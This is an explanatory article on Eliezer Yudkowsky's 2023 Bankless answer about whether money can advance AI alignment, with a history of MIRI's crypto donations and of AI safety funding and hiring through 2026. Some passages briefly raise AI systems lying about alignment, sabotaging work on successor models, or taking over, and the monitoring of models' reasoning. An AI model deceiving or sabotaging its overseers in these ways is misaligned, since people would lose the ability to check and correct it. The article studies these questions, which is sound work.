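# Yudkowsky's answer on Bankless about what money can do for AI alignment

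## What was asked on Bankless and what Yudkowsky answered

On 20 February 2023 the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released a long interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher who expects AI far smarter than humans to kill everyone. Late in the conversation he said he did not know how to turn very large sums of money into progress on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. People often paraphrase this as "money is not the bottleneck", but his actual answer was longer and more hedged, and it included a few things he would do with money.

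Yudkowsky had worked on the problem for about twenty years by then. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, according to the entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He also started LessWrong, a community blog where people argue at length about AI risk. When Bankless recorded him, he said he had time for podcasts because he was on something of a sabbatical, burned out and not in the best of health.

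MIRI is a small non-profit. By its own account (MIRI, 2025), from 2000 until about 2022 it mainly did technical research meant to let people build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. MIRI (2024) reported that its yearly expenses from 2019 to 2023 ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020. On the podcast, Yudkowsky talked about sums many times larger.

Yudkowsky uses "alignment" mainly for AI systems far more capable than humans, though the term can apply to any AI system. His example on Bankless was asking an AI to copy a strawberry, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world. Nobody can make such a copy today, so the AI would have to be capable enough to invent the technology, and he thinks nobody knows how to make a system that capable keep to the task. He thinks the problem starts in training. Natural selection shaped humans only to spread their genes,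 but they came to like sex and ice cream and invented condoms. Developers who train an AI toward one goal may likewise get a system that pursues a different one, and they may find out only when it operates in conditions its training didn't cover.

Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, the founders and hosts of Bankless, are heavily involved in crypto. According to *Ryan Sean Adams* and *David Hoffman*, two short profiles from the crypto media company Blockworks, Adams is an investor and Hoffman keeps 99% of his wealth in Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) with its own currency, ether. In the show notes to Bankless' *We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), the hosts thanked a crypto exchange among their sponsors and disclosed that their writers hold crypto. They had wanted to do an episode on AI because of ChatGPT, and had planned to end it by discussing how AI and crypto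 meet. They dropped that plan during the recording because, Adams said, it felt pointless by then. A couple of months later, in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, Hoffman explained that a crypto show was covering AI because somebody has to warn people when something big enough to threaten even crypto comes along.

Adams told Yudkowsky that he knew a lot of people in crypto, that many of them had made fortunes from it, and that they cared very much about humanity not ending. A few had already donated to MIRI.

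### The crypto gifts of 2021

In May 2021 MIRI announced its two largest individual donations up to then, both in crypto (*May 2021 Newsletter*, 2021). MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) gives the exact amounts. The larger gift came from an anonymous investor who had already given $1.01 million in ether in 2017. This time the investor sent 3,001 MKR, the governance tokens of MakerDAO (an Ethereum project behind a coin meant to hold a steady value), and MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor and co-founder of Ethereum, who had previously given more than $1 million, sent 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159. The only other contribution to MIRI between these two in size had been a grant of about $7.7 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020.

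Together the gifts came to just under $20 million, or between two and a half and four years of MIRI's spending. The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend no more than $2.5 million of their gift in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the last $5,592,829 only from 2025. So when Yudkowsky spoke in February 2023, at least $8 million of that gift was still unavailable to MIRI.

MIRI was not looking for money at the time. It had run no formal fundraiser since 2019, which it later attributed to the large gifts of 2020 and 2021 and to its decision to scale back its alignment research while it rethought its strategy in 2021 and 2022. With money in the bank and fewer projects than before, MIRI was in a fairly good position to notice that a big gift does not produce ideas, but its experience was a weak basis for judging whether the whole field was short of funds.

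### The exchange

Miotti and a user called "remember" (2023) transcribed the interview on LessWrong in *Full Transcript*. Their first version contained many errors, including a "fish-and-chain" reaction where Yudkowsky was talking about nuclear fission. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, posted a corrected version in March 2023, and Miotti and "remember" later replaced their text with his.

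Yudkowsky brought up money well before anyone asked him about it. Near the start, he said investors were pouring vast sums into AI, and that even if they wasted nearly all of it, 1% of $10 billion could still accomplish something, by which he meant something dangerous. Hoffman then asked what he would do with complete control over AI research for the 2020s. Yudkowsky said he would shut down the big computing clusters and put the famous scientists and talented young people on a large island, with some system for filtering their ideas through to him. Later, when Adams suggested that nobody knew how to design a friendly AI, Yudkowsky said he had some idea of what he would do if he were "in a 25-year-old body and had $10 billion". He added that with the backing of a major government, real security and more than $10 billion, one could run a Manhattan Project on the problem.

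Yudkowsky had a plan for $10 billion, or the beginnings of one, but it is easy to miss because it comes some way before the passage that people quote. He said he lacked youth, and he doubted that enough time was left.

Adams instead asked what a listener sobered by the conversation should do. He asked whether a Yudkowsky in his twenties who still had the stamina to fight should spend his time in the lab or educating people, and whether the issue was technical or social.

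Yudkowsky began by saying that he had no really good answers and that it depended on a person's talents. He looked first for what he calls security mindset, the habit of searching for ways a seemingly safe system will fail, and illustrated it with passwords. Most people only put a password on the system. A more careful designer also encrypts the password file. The deep version is to mix random data into each password and store only a scrambled form of the result, so that a thief who gets the file still cannot simply read the passwords. He said that someone who could think of that from scratch might try working on alignment. Someone who could think of an alternative to today's neural networks should not tell the world, and might perhaps work with Redwood Research, a small AI safety non-profit. Anyone who believed they had a clever trick for the existing networks was probably wrong, he said,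 though a person able to work out why in advance would be useful.

Yudkowsky then brought up money, unprompted. "The saner outfits do have uses for money," he said, but they "don't really have scalable uses for money". A scalable use is one that keeps producing results as the sum grows. He added that these groups do burn money, which seems to mean only that they have running costs. He started to say what he would not know how to do if someone gave MIRI a billion dollars, but broke off when it occurred to him that he might pay people to leave AI development. With another $50 million, he was "not quite sure what to do".

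Yudkowsky said that donors who gave the $50 million to MIRI would at least have the assurance that it would not "randomly spray money on looking like we're doing stuff". MIRI would hold the money until it found a helpful use for it, as it was already doing with "the last giant crypto donation somebody gave us". He said the same was probably true of Redwood Research. He apologised for sounding disorganised.

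Both figures were far above anything MIRI had ever received. Fifty million dollars would have covered six to nine years of its spending at 2019 to 2023 rates, and a billion would have lasted more than a century. Yudkowsky did not discuss what a gift of ordinary size would do at one of the saner outfits, though his first sentence on the subject implies that it would do something. He also did not say which crypto donation MIRI was holding back. If he meant the anonymous one, the donor had imposed part of that restraint in advance, whereas MIRI announced no such limit on Buterin's.

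In his follow-up, Adams did ask about money. He wanted to know what MIRI had done with the funds it had received from crypto donors and others, and what an organisation like it might pursue now. Yudkowsky mostly answered the first part. He said MIRI had pursued "a lot of lines of research that haven't really panned out", and called this respectable because nobody had known beforehand that they would fail. He argued that research you know will work is a pretence to show off to a funding agency.

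He then warned that keeping a research organisation honest in this way is hard, and that founders without the deep form of security mindset end up producing fake research and doing more harm than good. So he would not tell successful cryptocurrency people to "run off and start their own research outfits". Returning to Redwood, he said he was not sure it could scale with more money, but that a donor can give money to people who won't just run off and spend it, and wait for them to figure out how to scale later. This was about as close as he came to practical advice for a donor, and the advice was to give, provided one has found the right people.

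Adams also asked whether educating the world was a useful path. Yudkowsky gave himself and MIRI some credit for the world not being entirely unaware of the danger, but he was unsure how far education scales. He said that even if only a tenth of people can grasp the problem, that is still a lot of people, but he did not know what they would then do.

### Where the retelling departs from the record

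A Bankless host asked the questions on behalf of his listeners, and the first was about their time. Nobody in the episode offered Yudkowsky money, and he brought up the billion dollars himself. The usual short version instead has someone with crypto wealth asking how to spend it on alignment, and Yudkowsky replying that money is not the bottleneck.

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage currently limits output, so adding more of the other inputs achieves little. The word occurs twice in the interview, both times when Yudkowsky was comparing natural selection with the method engineers use to train neural networks. He was talking about how much information gets through, not funding.

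"Money is not the bottleneck" is a fair enough paraphrase of Yudkowsky's view of MIRI. If the institute could not think what to do with another $50 million, money was not holding it back. But the phrase sounds like a finding about the whole field, while on the podcast he was describing what he himself would or would not know how to do with two or three very large sums, and he hedged most of it with "might" or "not quite sure". People who retell the answer also tend to leave out his exceptions: paying people to leave AI development, the plan for $10 billion, and the option of giving to a careful group that will wait.

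He came closer to the broad claim in a follow-up session with listeners on Twitter Spaces. Hoffman suggested that the AI companies were not doing even 1% of the alignment work they needed to do. Yudkowsky replied that they could spend perhaps ten times as much without getting to 10% of what was needed, because the question was how to spend the resources at all. The wording of the exchange is uncertain. *Transcript* (vonk, 2023) contains so many errors that Bensinger doubted it was of much use except to a very careful reader, and in Bensinger's own version the "10" is in brackets with a question mark.

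Just before he turned to money, Yudkowsky praised people "in crypto" who are good at breaking things and suggested that some of them might go into breaking AI systems. He meant cryptography, but listeners to a cryptocurrency podcast could have heard a compliment to them, or even a job offer. Bensinger also corrected this word, printing it as "crypto[graphy]" with brackets to mark his addition. A reader who had gone back to the recording objected that Yudkowsky only said "crypto", and that he might have been using the audience's own subject as a bridge to cryptography. Bensinger pointed to Yudkowsky's tone of voice and to his older writing on computer security, where he makes the same argument about codebreakers. Yudkowsky's next few sentences support Bensinger's reading, because in them he said that breaking existing "cryptographical systems" is how we learn who the real experts are.

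Bensinger also made a smaller correction to the punctuation. In the first transcript, Yudkowsky seemed to say that he trusted a list of organisations, including the AI company Anthropic. In the corrected version, Redwood is the only one he really trusted, and he immediately added that it was tiny.

Yudkowsky also thanked donors, though the short version can leave the impression that he turned them away. Adams closed the episode by pointing listeners to MIRI's website and mentioning that Buterin had given to it. Yudkowsky, who had spent an hour and a half explaining why he expected everyone to die, then said he was grateful for the crypto community's support and told them, "You really made a difference."

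## Why Yudkowsky doubted that money could buy alignment research

Yudkowsky never laid out his reasons in order on Bankless, but four can be pieced together from the interview, the follow-up session and his earlier posts. He thought that nobody knows which research would work, that donors cannot simply hire the few people who might find out, that funders cannot tell real alignment work from imitation, and that money spent on the wrong work does harm. All four claims are open to serious objections. His idea for spending a billion dollars, paying people to leave AI development, avoids most of these four problems.

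### Nobody knows what to fund

Yudkowsky guessed that AI companies could spend ten times as much on alignment without reaching a tenth of what they need, because he doubted that researchers could solve the problem by trial and error. He told Bankless he was sure that a way to align powerful AI exists, and that people would find it if they could try over and over. But he thinks the first failure with a capable enough system would kill everyone, and that the systems available for practice are too weak to show the problems that matter. Engineers trying to make AI more capable can test whether an idea works. People working on alignment can run "very crude, very early experiments" on today's models, he said, but he thinks these only look related to the real problem.

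Some researchers now think the existing methods may be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) includes an interview with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research.

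Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it. Progress has been smooth, models improve fairly slowly during training, and a new model costs so much that he doesn't expect any single one to give its owner a decisive advantage. He also points out that developers train models on huge amounts of human writing, which gives the models a good grasp of human values before anyone tries to instil those values.

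Yudkowsky had already answered the point about values in the follow-up session. He agreed that a model that predicts people well must contain some knowledge of what they value, and called this a distant glimmer of hope. But nobody knows how to locate that knowledge inside the model and make it control what the model does. As for trial and error, several researchers who see progress told Transformer that the hard part is still to come. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, said the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects a lot to break once they are. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but too slowly given the higher stakes.

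Paul Christiano is a harder case for the optimists. On Bankless, Yudkowsky named him as the main technical voice opposing his view. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. He led alignment work at OpenAI and joined the board of its non-profit in September 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that two months later he opened a lecture in Toronto by saying he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Patel (2026), who interviewed him that month, sums up his view of the technical prospects in *Paul Christiano*. Christiano expects better training to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than humans at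 almost everything.

That is alarming, but a donor still has work to fund. If six approaches each had an independent one-in-five chance of working, there would be about a 74% chance that at least one worked, and a donor should want to pay for all six. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He puts it at 7% given political will for international coordination and a lot of investment in safety, and he told Transformer that developing ways to oversee stronger models has received less effort than he had hoped. In *How hard a problem is alignment*, an Alignment Forum writer guesses that the job is 10% to 20% done and wants the field to more than double its growth rate.

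Uncertainty alone doesn't justify Yudkowsky's doubt that money could buy alignment research. His argument also depends on his belief that every approach anyone can name has only a tiny chance of working. A donor who is less pessimistic about those approaches would have research to fund.

### The right people are hard to hire

Late in 2021 a LessWrong reader asked Yudkowsky what he thought about "unironically hiring" the celebrated mathematician Terence Tao. Yudkowsky replied that "we'd absolutely pay him" if he showed up wanting to work on alignment. But he said that whenever he had asked about trying anything like this, all the advisers had told him that you can't pay people at Tao's level to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that "we" had already verified extensively that this doesn't work particularly well for university professors.

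The reader thought somebody should test this on Tao. There was plenty of money, many of the people involved expected to have little time left, and Tao might not behave like an ordinary very good professor. The mathematician John von Neumann had occasionally done contract work for extraordinary sums. Another reader asked whether Tao had actually declined an offer, or whether people were assuming he would have got in touch if he were interested. This reader thought that was a poor assumption because so few people had heard of MIRI. Somebody else quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying he had talked to Tao about the problem.

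Yudkowsky did not say which professors had received offers or how much money was involved, and nobody in the exchange reported that Tao had received an offer. The readers have the stronger argument on whether Tao would have taken the job, because the evidence against asking him was second-hand and asking takes little effort.

He made a stronger argument in June 2022 in "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He wrote that you cannot pay $5 million apiece to "legible geniuses" from other fields and expect great alignment work. He meant people whose talent is easy to recognise because people in their field can quickly find out who is right. Such people may do much worse where they get no feedback when they are wrong, and they probably don't know where the real difficulties in alignment lie. If so, Tao might accept the money, work hard and still produce nothing useful.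 Making him an offer would not show whether he could do useful work, at least not for years.

In the same passage Yudkowsky conceded that very talented people have a better chance than a random person, especially if they are in their twenties, are genuinely interested and have done the reading. He also had slightly more hope for funders credibly promising to pay a lot for good work after anyone produces it, and keeping this separate from bets on people who might produce it later. A reader from the prediction-market company Manifold Markets replied that he desperately wanted to build such a system. Funders would not have to pick geniuses in advance, but somebody would still have to decide whose work deserved the money.

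Yudkowsky may also have exaggerated how rare the right people are. He wrote that a real peer could have produced his list without prompting, and that apparently nobody had. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, responded with five more problems off the top of his head. Yudkowsky encouraged him to turn them into a post and keep going, though he said he had been trying to list difficulties more central than these.

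### Funders cannot tell good work from bad

In "AGI Ruin" Yudkowsky wrote that funders could not judge alignment work unless he stood over their shoulders, and that he didn't have the stamina for it. In the follow-up session he said that without such a judge, people who are desperate to help get a grant and then turn out papers because they have to show the funder some progress. He didn't accuse them of bad faith, but they need results by a deadline, on a problem where real results are hard to tell from apparent ones.

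Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, described a related difficulty in a reply to Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), an essay on the recent history of the field. He wrote that you get almost no credit for steps not taken. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem as people do on paper. Its members didn't write up these ideas, because they didn't want to speed up AI, and went on with other research. Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and become better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and getting funding until 2026.

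If he is right, funders were bad at recognising restraint, much as Yudkowsky would expect. But a careful group was also short of money, so a donor with better judgement could have found work worth funding.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing AI systems that are hard for people to check, objected to this way of judging research. He thinks that practical applications are a good way to find out which insights are real, and that researchers who rely on their own sense of deep progress are likely to fall for intellectual fads. He told Ngo that he was overrating anyone's ability to recognise progress by argument. The criticism applies at least as well to Yudkowsky, who offers his own judgement as the standard.

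Another participant answered that companies already have a reason to solve the problems they can see, because those problems make the product harder to sell. Companies are likely to neglect problems that haven't shown up yet, and a donor could do the most good there. But practical applications reveal the least about those problems, so the donor would again have to rely on somebody's judgement.

In Bankless's follow-up session, Adams asked whether a very capable AI could work out how to solve alignment and tell us. Yudkowsky replied that people would have to solve the problem themselves before they could trust the AI's answer. "How do you even tell if it's lying about alignment?" he asked. Advice about alignment is much harder to check than a claim about the strength of sapphire, because it involves computers, human weaknesses and intelligent adversaries, and a wrong answer might look fine.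 He would rather have an AI work on nanotechnology.

This matters more in 2026 than it did then. Patel summarizes Christiano's view as the hope that AIs will figure out the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. If they can, a donor could buy alignment research as computing time, and the complaint that the work doesn't scale would be much weaker, though people would still have to check the results.

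Marks said that such a plan requires each generation of AI not to take over or sabotage the work on the next one, and to be good enough at that work to help keep its successor safe. Much of the work consists of tasks that nobody can reliably score with a number, such as investigating an incident and reporting what happened. Ngo replied that developers have no solid signal of how close they are to an AI takeover, so the plan can seem to be working until it fails.

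### Badly spent money does harm

Yudkowsky expected even the podcast to do more harm than good, because many listeners would come forward with the same clever ideas he had been arguing against for twenty years. Grants would presumably attract more such people. His worst example of good intentions going wrong was OpenAI. When Elon Musk attended a conference on AI risk, Yudkowsky hoped that powerful people were finally noticing the danger. OpenAI came out of that conference, and he considered it close to the worst possible response, since it meant spreading and speeding up a technology that nobody knew how to control.

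Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers themselves caused much of the speedup in AI progress. Christiano and others developed RLHF as a step toward supervising AIs smarter than their supervisors, but it also made language models much more useful as products. Some alignment researchers joined OpenAI's WebGPT project, which let a model browse the internet, partly because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. A researcher from that period described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", and as Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of the project's code.

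He describes the other companies similarly. DeepMind started its first large language model after Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI and persuaded people there that they were falling behind. Anthropic presented its first paper as alignment research, but had to build a general-purpose assistant to have something to align.

Christiano has defended his part in this. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good dialogue. Ngo points to OpenAI's finding that raters preferred the output of a small model trained with RLHF to that of a model more than a hundred times its size. Beth Barnes, another researcher, told Ngo that this comparison probably makes the small model look better than it is, because it had been trained to produce output that kind of rater liked.

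Marks accepted many of Ngo's examples but not his conclusion. He said that progress on alignment was bound to help sell AI, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He also thinks Ngo gave too little weight to the benefits. Current models could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't, and they write out something like their reasoning in plain language, which people can monitor. Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he is more confident that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended should not have great power.

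This evidence is somewhat indirect for a donor, since Ngo writes mainly about where people chose to work and how they justified it. It does suggest that the label "alignment research" is a poor guide to what a grant will pay for. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes Ngo's list of current mistakes, which includes building automated alignment researchers. An AI that is good at alignment research will probably be good at other AI research too, so a donor who pays for such an AI may well get both kinds of research.

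### Paying people to leave

Yudkowsky's idea for spending a billion dollars avoids most of these problems. The money would go to developers who share their work with everyone. They would quit and live somewhere like an island, where nobody would expect discoveries from them. The donor wouldn't need to know which research works, the recruits wouldn't have to find alignment interesting, and anyone could check whether they had left their jobs.

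The price is a problem, though. At $1 million a year for ten years, each person costs $10 million, so $1 billion removes 100 researchers, or ten if each costs $100 million. Ten years is a fair assumption, since Yudkowsky told Bankless that the end could be three years away or fifteen.

The higher price is realistic for a few top researchers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and Meta's technology chief replied that only a small number of senior people were getting offers near that size. That summer the New York Times reported that Meta had agreed to pay one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. At that rate, $1 billion would remove four people for four years. Ordinary researchers cost far less. One participant in the 2026 discussion of Ngo's essay thought he could earn ten times his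 current income by making AI more capable, and said he was giving up a few million dollars. An offer of $1 million a year might therefore appeal to many researchers, but not to the ones their employers would miss most.

The effect of 100 departures would depend on where they happened. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, there were plausibly at least 100,000 AI and machine learning researchers in the world around 2023, and OpenAI had around 400 staff. A hundred people would be at most 0.1% of those researchers but a quarter of OpenAI's staff.

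Employers would also hire replacements. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that if everyone worried about AI had stayed out of the field, Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would still have made progress, only more slowly. Ngo's account of Irving's move to DeepMind suggests that one person can sometimes greatly change a company's direction, but Irving arrived when few people there took language models seriously. By February 2023, every company had seen from ChatGPT what to build, and a handful of resignations would have delayed them much less.

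Yudkowsky's interest in work that people broadcast helps his case a little, because a researcher who publishes is useful to every AI company, while a replacement who works in secret is useful to only one. But a standing offer of $10 million to leave AI development would also give people a reason to enter the field. A buy-out would probably gain some time, though perhaps not very much for $1 billion.

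The lack of promising research and the shortage of people able to do it are reasons to doubt that money can buy technical research, but they aren't reasons against paying people to leave or funding a political campaign. The difficulty of judging results applies to any work whose effects are hard to see, but a resignation or a new law is easy enough to verify. Only the warning that badly directed money does harm applies to spending in general, and even that is a reason to spend carefully rather than not at all. Yudkowsky had a separate reason for passing over politics in 2023. He told Bankless that anyone hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem.

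## Whether alignment work lacks money, people or the ability to judge projects

Yudkowsky told Bankless that even the saner alignment groups had no scalable uses for money. The people who fund and staff such groups have argued about this for years, and the evidence differs by year. Until 2022, many insiders said they had money to spare. In 2023, good projects lacked funding, and by 2026 the largest funder had more money than its staff could find uses for.

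### Three kinds of shortage

Suppose a fund has $10 million for alignment research, and a researcher costs $250,000 a year. The fund could pay 40 researchers for a year, but only 15 credible people apply, and its staff have time to assess only 10 of them. It hires those 10 for $2.5 million and leaves $7.5 million unspent. Doubling the grant money wouldn't increase the number of hires, but paying for another assessor might let the fund hire all 15. To hire more than that, someone would have to train more researchers.

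This fund is evaluation-constrained because it has money and applicants but too few people who can tell good projects from bad. With enough assessors, it would become talent-constrained, meaning that money would go unspent because too few people could do the work. If 100 credible people had applied and the staff could assess them all, the fund would be funding-constrained, because 60 good researchers would go without money. A donor can help even an evaluation-constrained fund by paying for something other than grants.

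The example works like a factory line, where the slowest machine limits output. A LessWrong commenter objected that AI safety doesn't work this way. More money and more people each get more work done, and those who call one of them "the constraint" usually mean only that a bit more of it would help more than a bit more of the other. Funders already try to balance the two, so the difference may be small. Another commenter replied that the same mathematics covers both cases, and that the factory is the extreme one, where speeding up any machine except the slowest achieves nothing.

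A recruiter for MIRI once gave an example of how hard it can be to tell a lack of talent from a lack of money. If MIRI offers $50,000 a year for a world-class researcher and finds nobody, it could be described as lacking either. MIRI had more trouble finding mathematicians than raising funds at the time, but the recruiter said more money would have made mathematicians much easier to find. It would have paid for university seminars and for full-time recruiters who knew the technical work, and MIRI could only start such programmes if it knew the money would keep coming.

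The factory picture is probably about right over a few months, since nobody can train a senior researcher or a good assessor that fast. Over several years, money can buy at least some of both. Yudkowsky would say that it can't buy the rare people he has in mind, but that claim doesn't extend to talent in general.

### From spare money to a shortage

In 2021 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, argued that effective altruists had more money than people to spend it on. Since 2015 the capital committed by donors had grown by about 37% a year, while the number of engaged people had grown by only 14%. For roles such as research lead or grantmaker, he would typically rather have had one more suitable person than another donor giving $400,000 to $4 million a year. His figures covered the whole movement, not just AI safety, and depended heavily on the price of technology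 shares and crypto. By August 2022 he reported that the committed capital had halved.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had a charitable arm, the Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and had given about $32 million to AI safety projects by August, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and many groups had to return the money they had received in the previous three months. The Future Fund had also encouraged people to start projects, so after it closed, more people in the field were looking for funding and less was available.

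Yudkowsky spoke to Bankless three months later, when the shortage was only beginning to show. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, had already raised its standards. It calculated that 28% of its earlier grants from 2022 would not have met the new ones. In July 2023 it had less than $1 million in reserve and was spending about $1 million a month, according to its report *April 2023* (2023).

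That month John Wentworth, an alignment researcher living on one of its grants, wrote on LessWrong that grantmakers now lacked money, after years of telling him they lacked promising people and projects to fund. He wasn't a grantmaker, and he said that his account was mostly word of mouth and that he didn't know whether the change would last.

The best figures came from Lightspeed Grants, a new fund Wentworth had cited, which planned to give away $5 million. About 600 applicants asked it for some $150 million, or $350 million if it would fund everything they could use. One applicant calculated that it could meet about 3% of the requests. But in the discussion of *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* (2023), one of Lightspeed's evaluators wrote that he had found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met his usual standard, and might have found another $5 million to $10 million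 with more time. So about seven-eighths of the money requested did not meet his standard, but the rest was still three or four times what the fund had planned to spend.

Other replies were mixed. A representative of FAR.AI, a research non-profit, said it could definitely use more funding, though it would still rather hire a good person than have them take another job and donate. Someone who had asked staff at Open Philanthropy, by far the largest funder, was told that it had too few qualified grantmakers to hand out money fast enough. Another participant pointed out that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its bar for grants because less money was available.

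Both could be right, because the shortage was worst for small grants. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging $38,000. A small grant probably takes nearly as much work to assess as a large one, so an established organisation could get a million dollars more easily than an unknown individual could get ten thousand.

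Wentworth said he would prefer no funding to government funding, because government money would flood the field with useless work and politicians would then defer to experts from that field. He thought cancer research survives useless work because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, whereas alignment has no such test. A critic cited France, where the state pays for a large number of permanent academic posts and mathematicians have won 13 of 66 Fields Medals. Someone else replied that anyone can follow a proof and be sure it is valid, while an alignment paper can contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems.

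McAleese thought that money, talent and leadership all limited the field to some extent. His example was MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. In summer 2023 it received 460 applications and accepted about 60 people, and it cost less than $1 million. He therefore doubted that either money or applicants had run out, and guessed that the field was short of people who could mentor newcomers or create another programme like it.

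### The case for spending much more

A founder of Apollo Research, a new AI safety organisation, argued in 2023 that the field should start many more organisations. He estimated that there were 2 to 20 times as many people able to contribute as places for them. The lower figure was for people who could do useful work within a month, and the higher one for those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people a starter package worth $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year. If a group failed, its members could take what they had learned to another one.

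He admitted that he was biased and that his estimate was an intuition based on his own hiring and on the people he had seen other groups reject. He responded to the shortage of mentors by saying that all senior people started out junior and that many fairly junior people would already make good mentors. That is plausible for running experiments, but less reassuring for anyone who shares Yudkowsky's worry about founders who don't know what real progress looks like.

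Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted something closer to the American crash programme for a covid vaccine, with billion-dollar projects and the best machine learning researchers. In 2023 he counted about 300 alignment researchers, about seven of them on the OpenAI team studying how to supervise systems smarter than people. He argued that such a small effort couldn't have built GPT-4 either, so its failure to solve alignment was hardly evidence that nobody could. This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes from MIRI's disappointments that money is useless.

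A contributor to the EA Forum collected more extravagant ideas, such as a guaranteed income for everyone working only on alignment, a purpose-built town with free rent, and a network of universities. One idea addresses Yudkowsky's main worry about people, that security mindset is rare, by funding a serious study of whether anyone can teach it and how quickly. A more modest project would be an office that checks and formalises other researchers' results. Neither project requires the donor to know which line of alignment research will succeed.

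### Money and people in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

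Others are growing too. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, and the running total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. FAR.AI, which had needed money in 2023, secured over $30 million in 2025, according to its announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Funding from the main philanthropic funders adds up to roughly half a billion dollars for 2025 and perhaps $1.8 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure includes plans and guesses, and counts some money twice where one funder gives through another. It leaves out most of what AI companies and governments spend.

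Governments and companies began putting in their own money in 2023. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, and the US National Science Foundation planned $20 million in safety grants over two years, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI offered $10 million in research grants. In March 2026, the non-profit that controls OpenAI pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year for all its causes, including the life sciences (Associated Press, 2026). One outside estimate of the share for AI safety and related work is $250 million.

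The number of people has grown more slowly. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on other AI safety work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thinks these estimates miss many people at companies and universities. Still, if the total reached about 1,400 in 2026, as one extrapolation suggests, philanthropists alone would be spending well over $1 million for each person in the field, even though companies pay many of those people's salaries. That is more than four times the hypothetical researcher's $250,000, although real grants also pay for computing.

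Plenty of people want to join the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about their hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, or more than 33 applicants for each place. MATS had fewer than eight per place in 2023, though one person may apply to several programmes. The review estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete fellowships in 2026, more than the whole field employed a year earlier. Yet many programmes take fewer people than they have room for, and organisations struggle to find research managers and heads of operations. In MATS interviews in late 2025, employers said that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, so they hire people who need hardly any supervision.

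The field therefore has both a surplus and a shortage of people, so calling it "talent-constrained" will mislead a young applicant.

Much more money may be coming, because Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of theirs. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. The shares opened 34% higher, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), which would make the pledge worth about $150 billion on paper. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. If 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, it would match, at the listing price, what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026.

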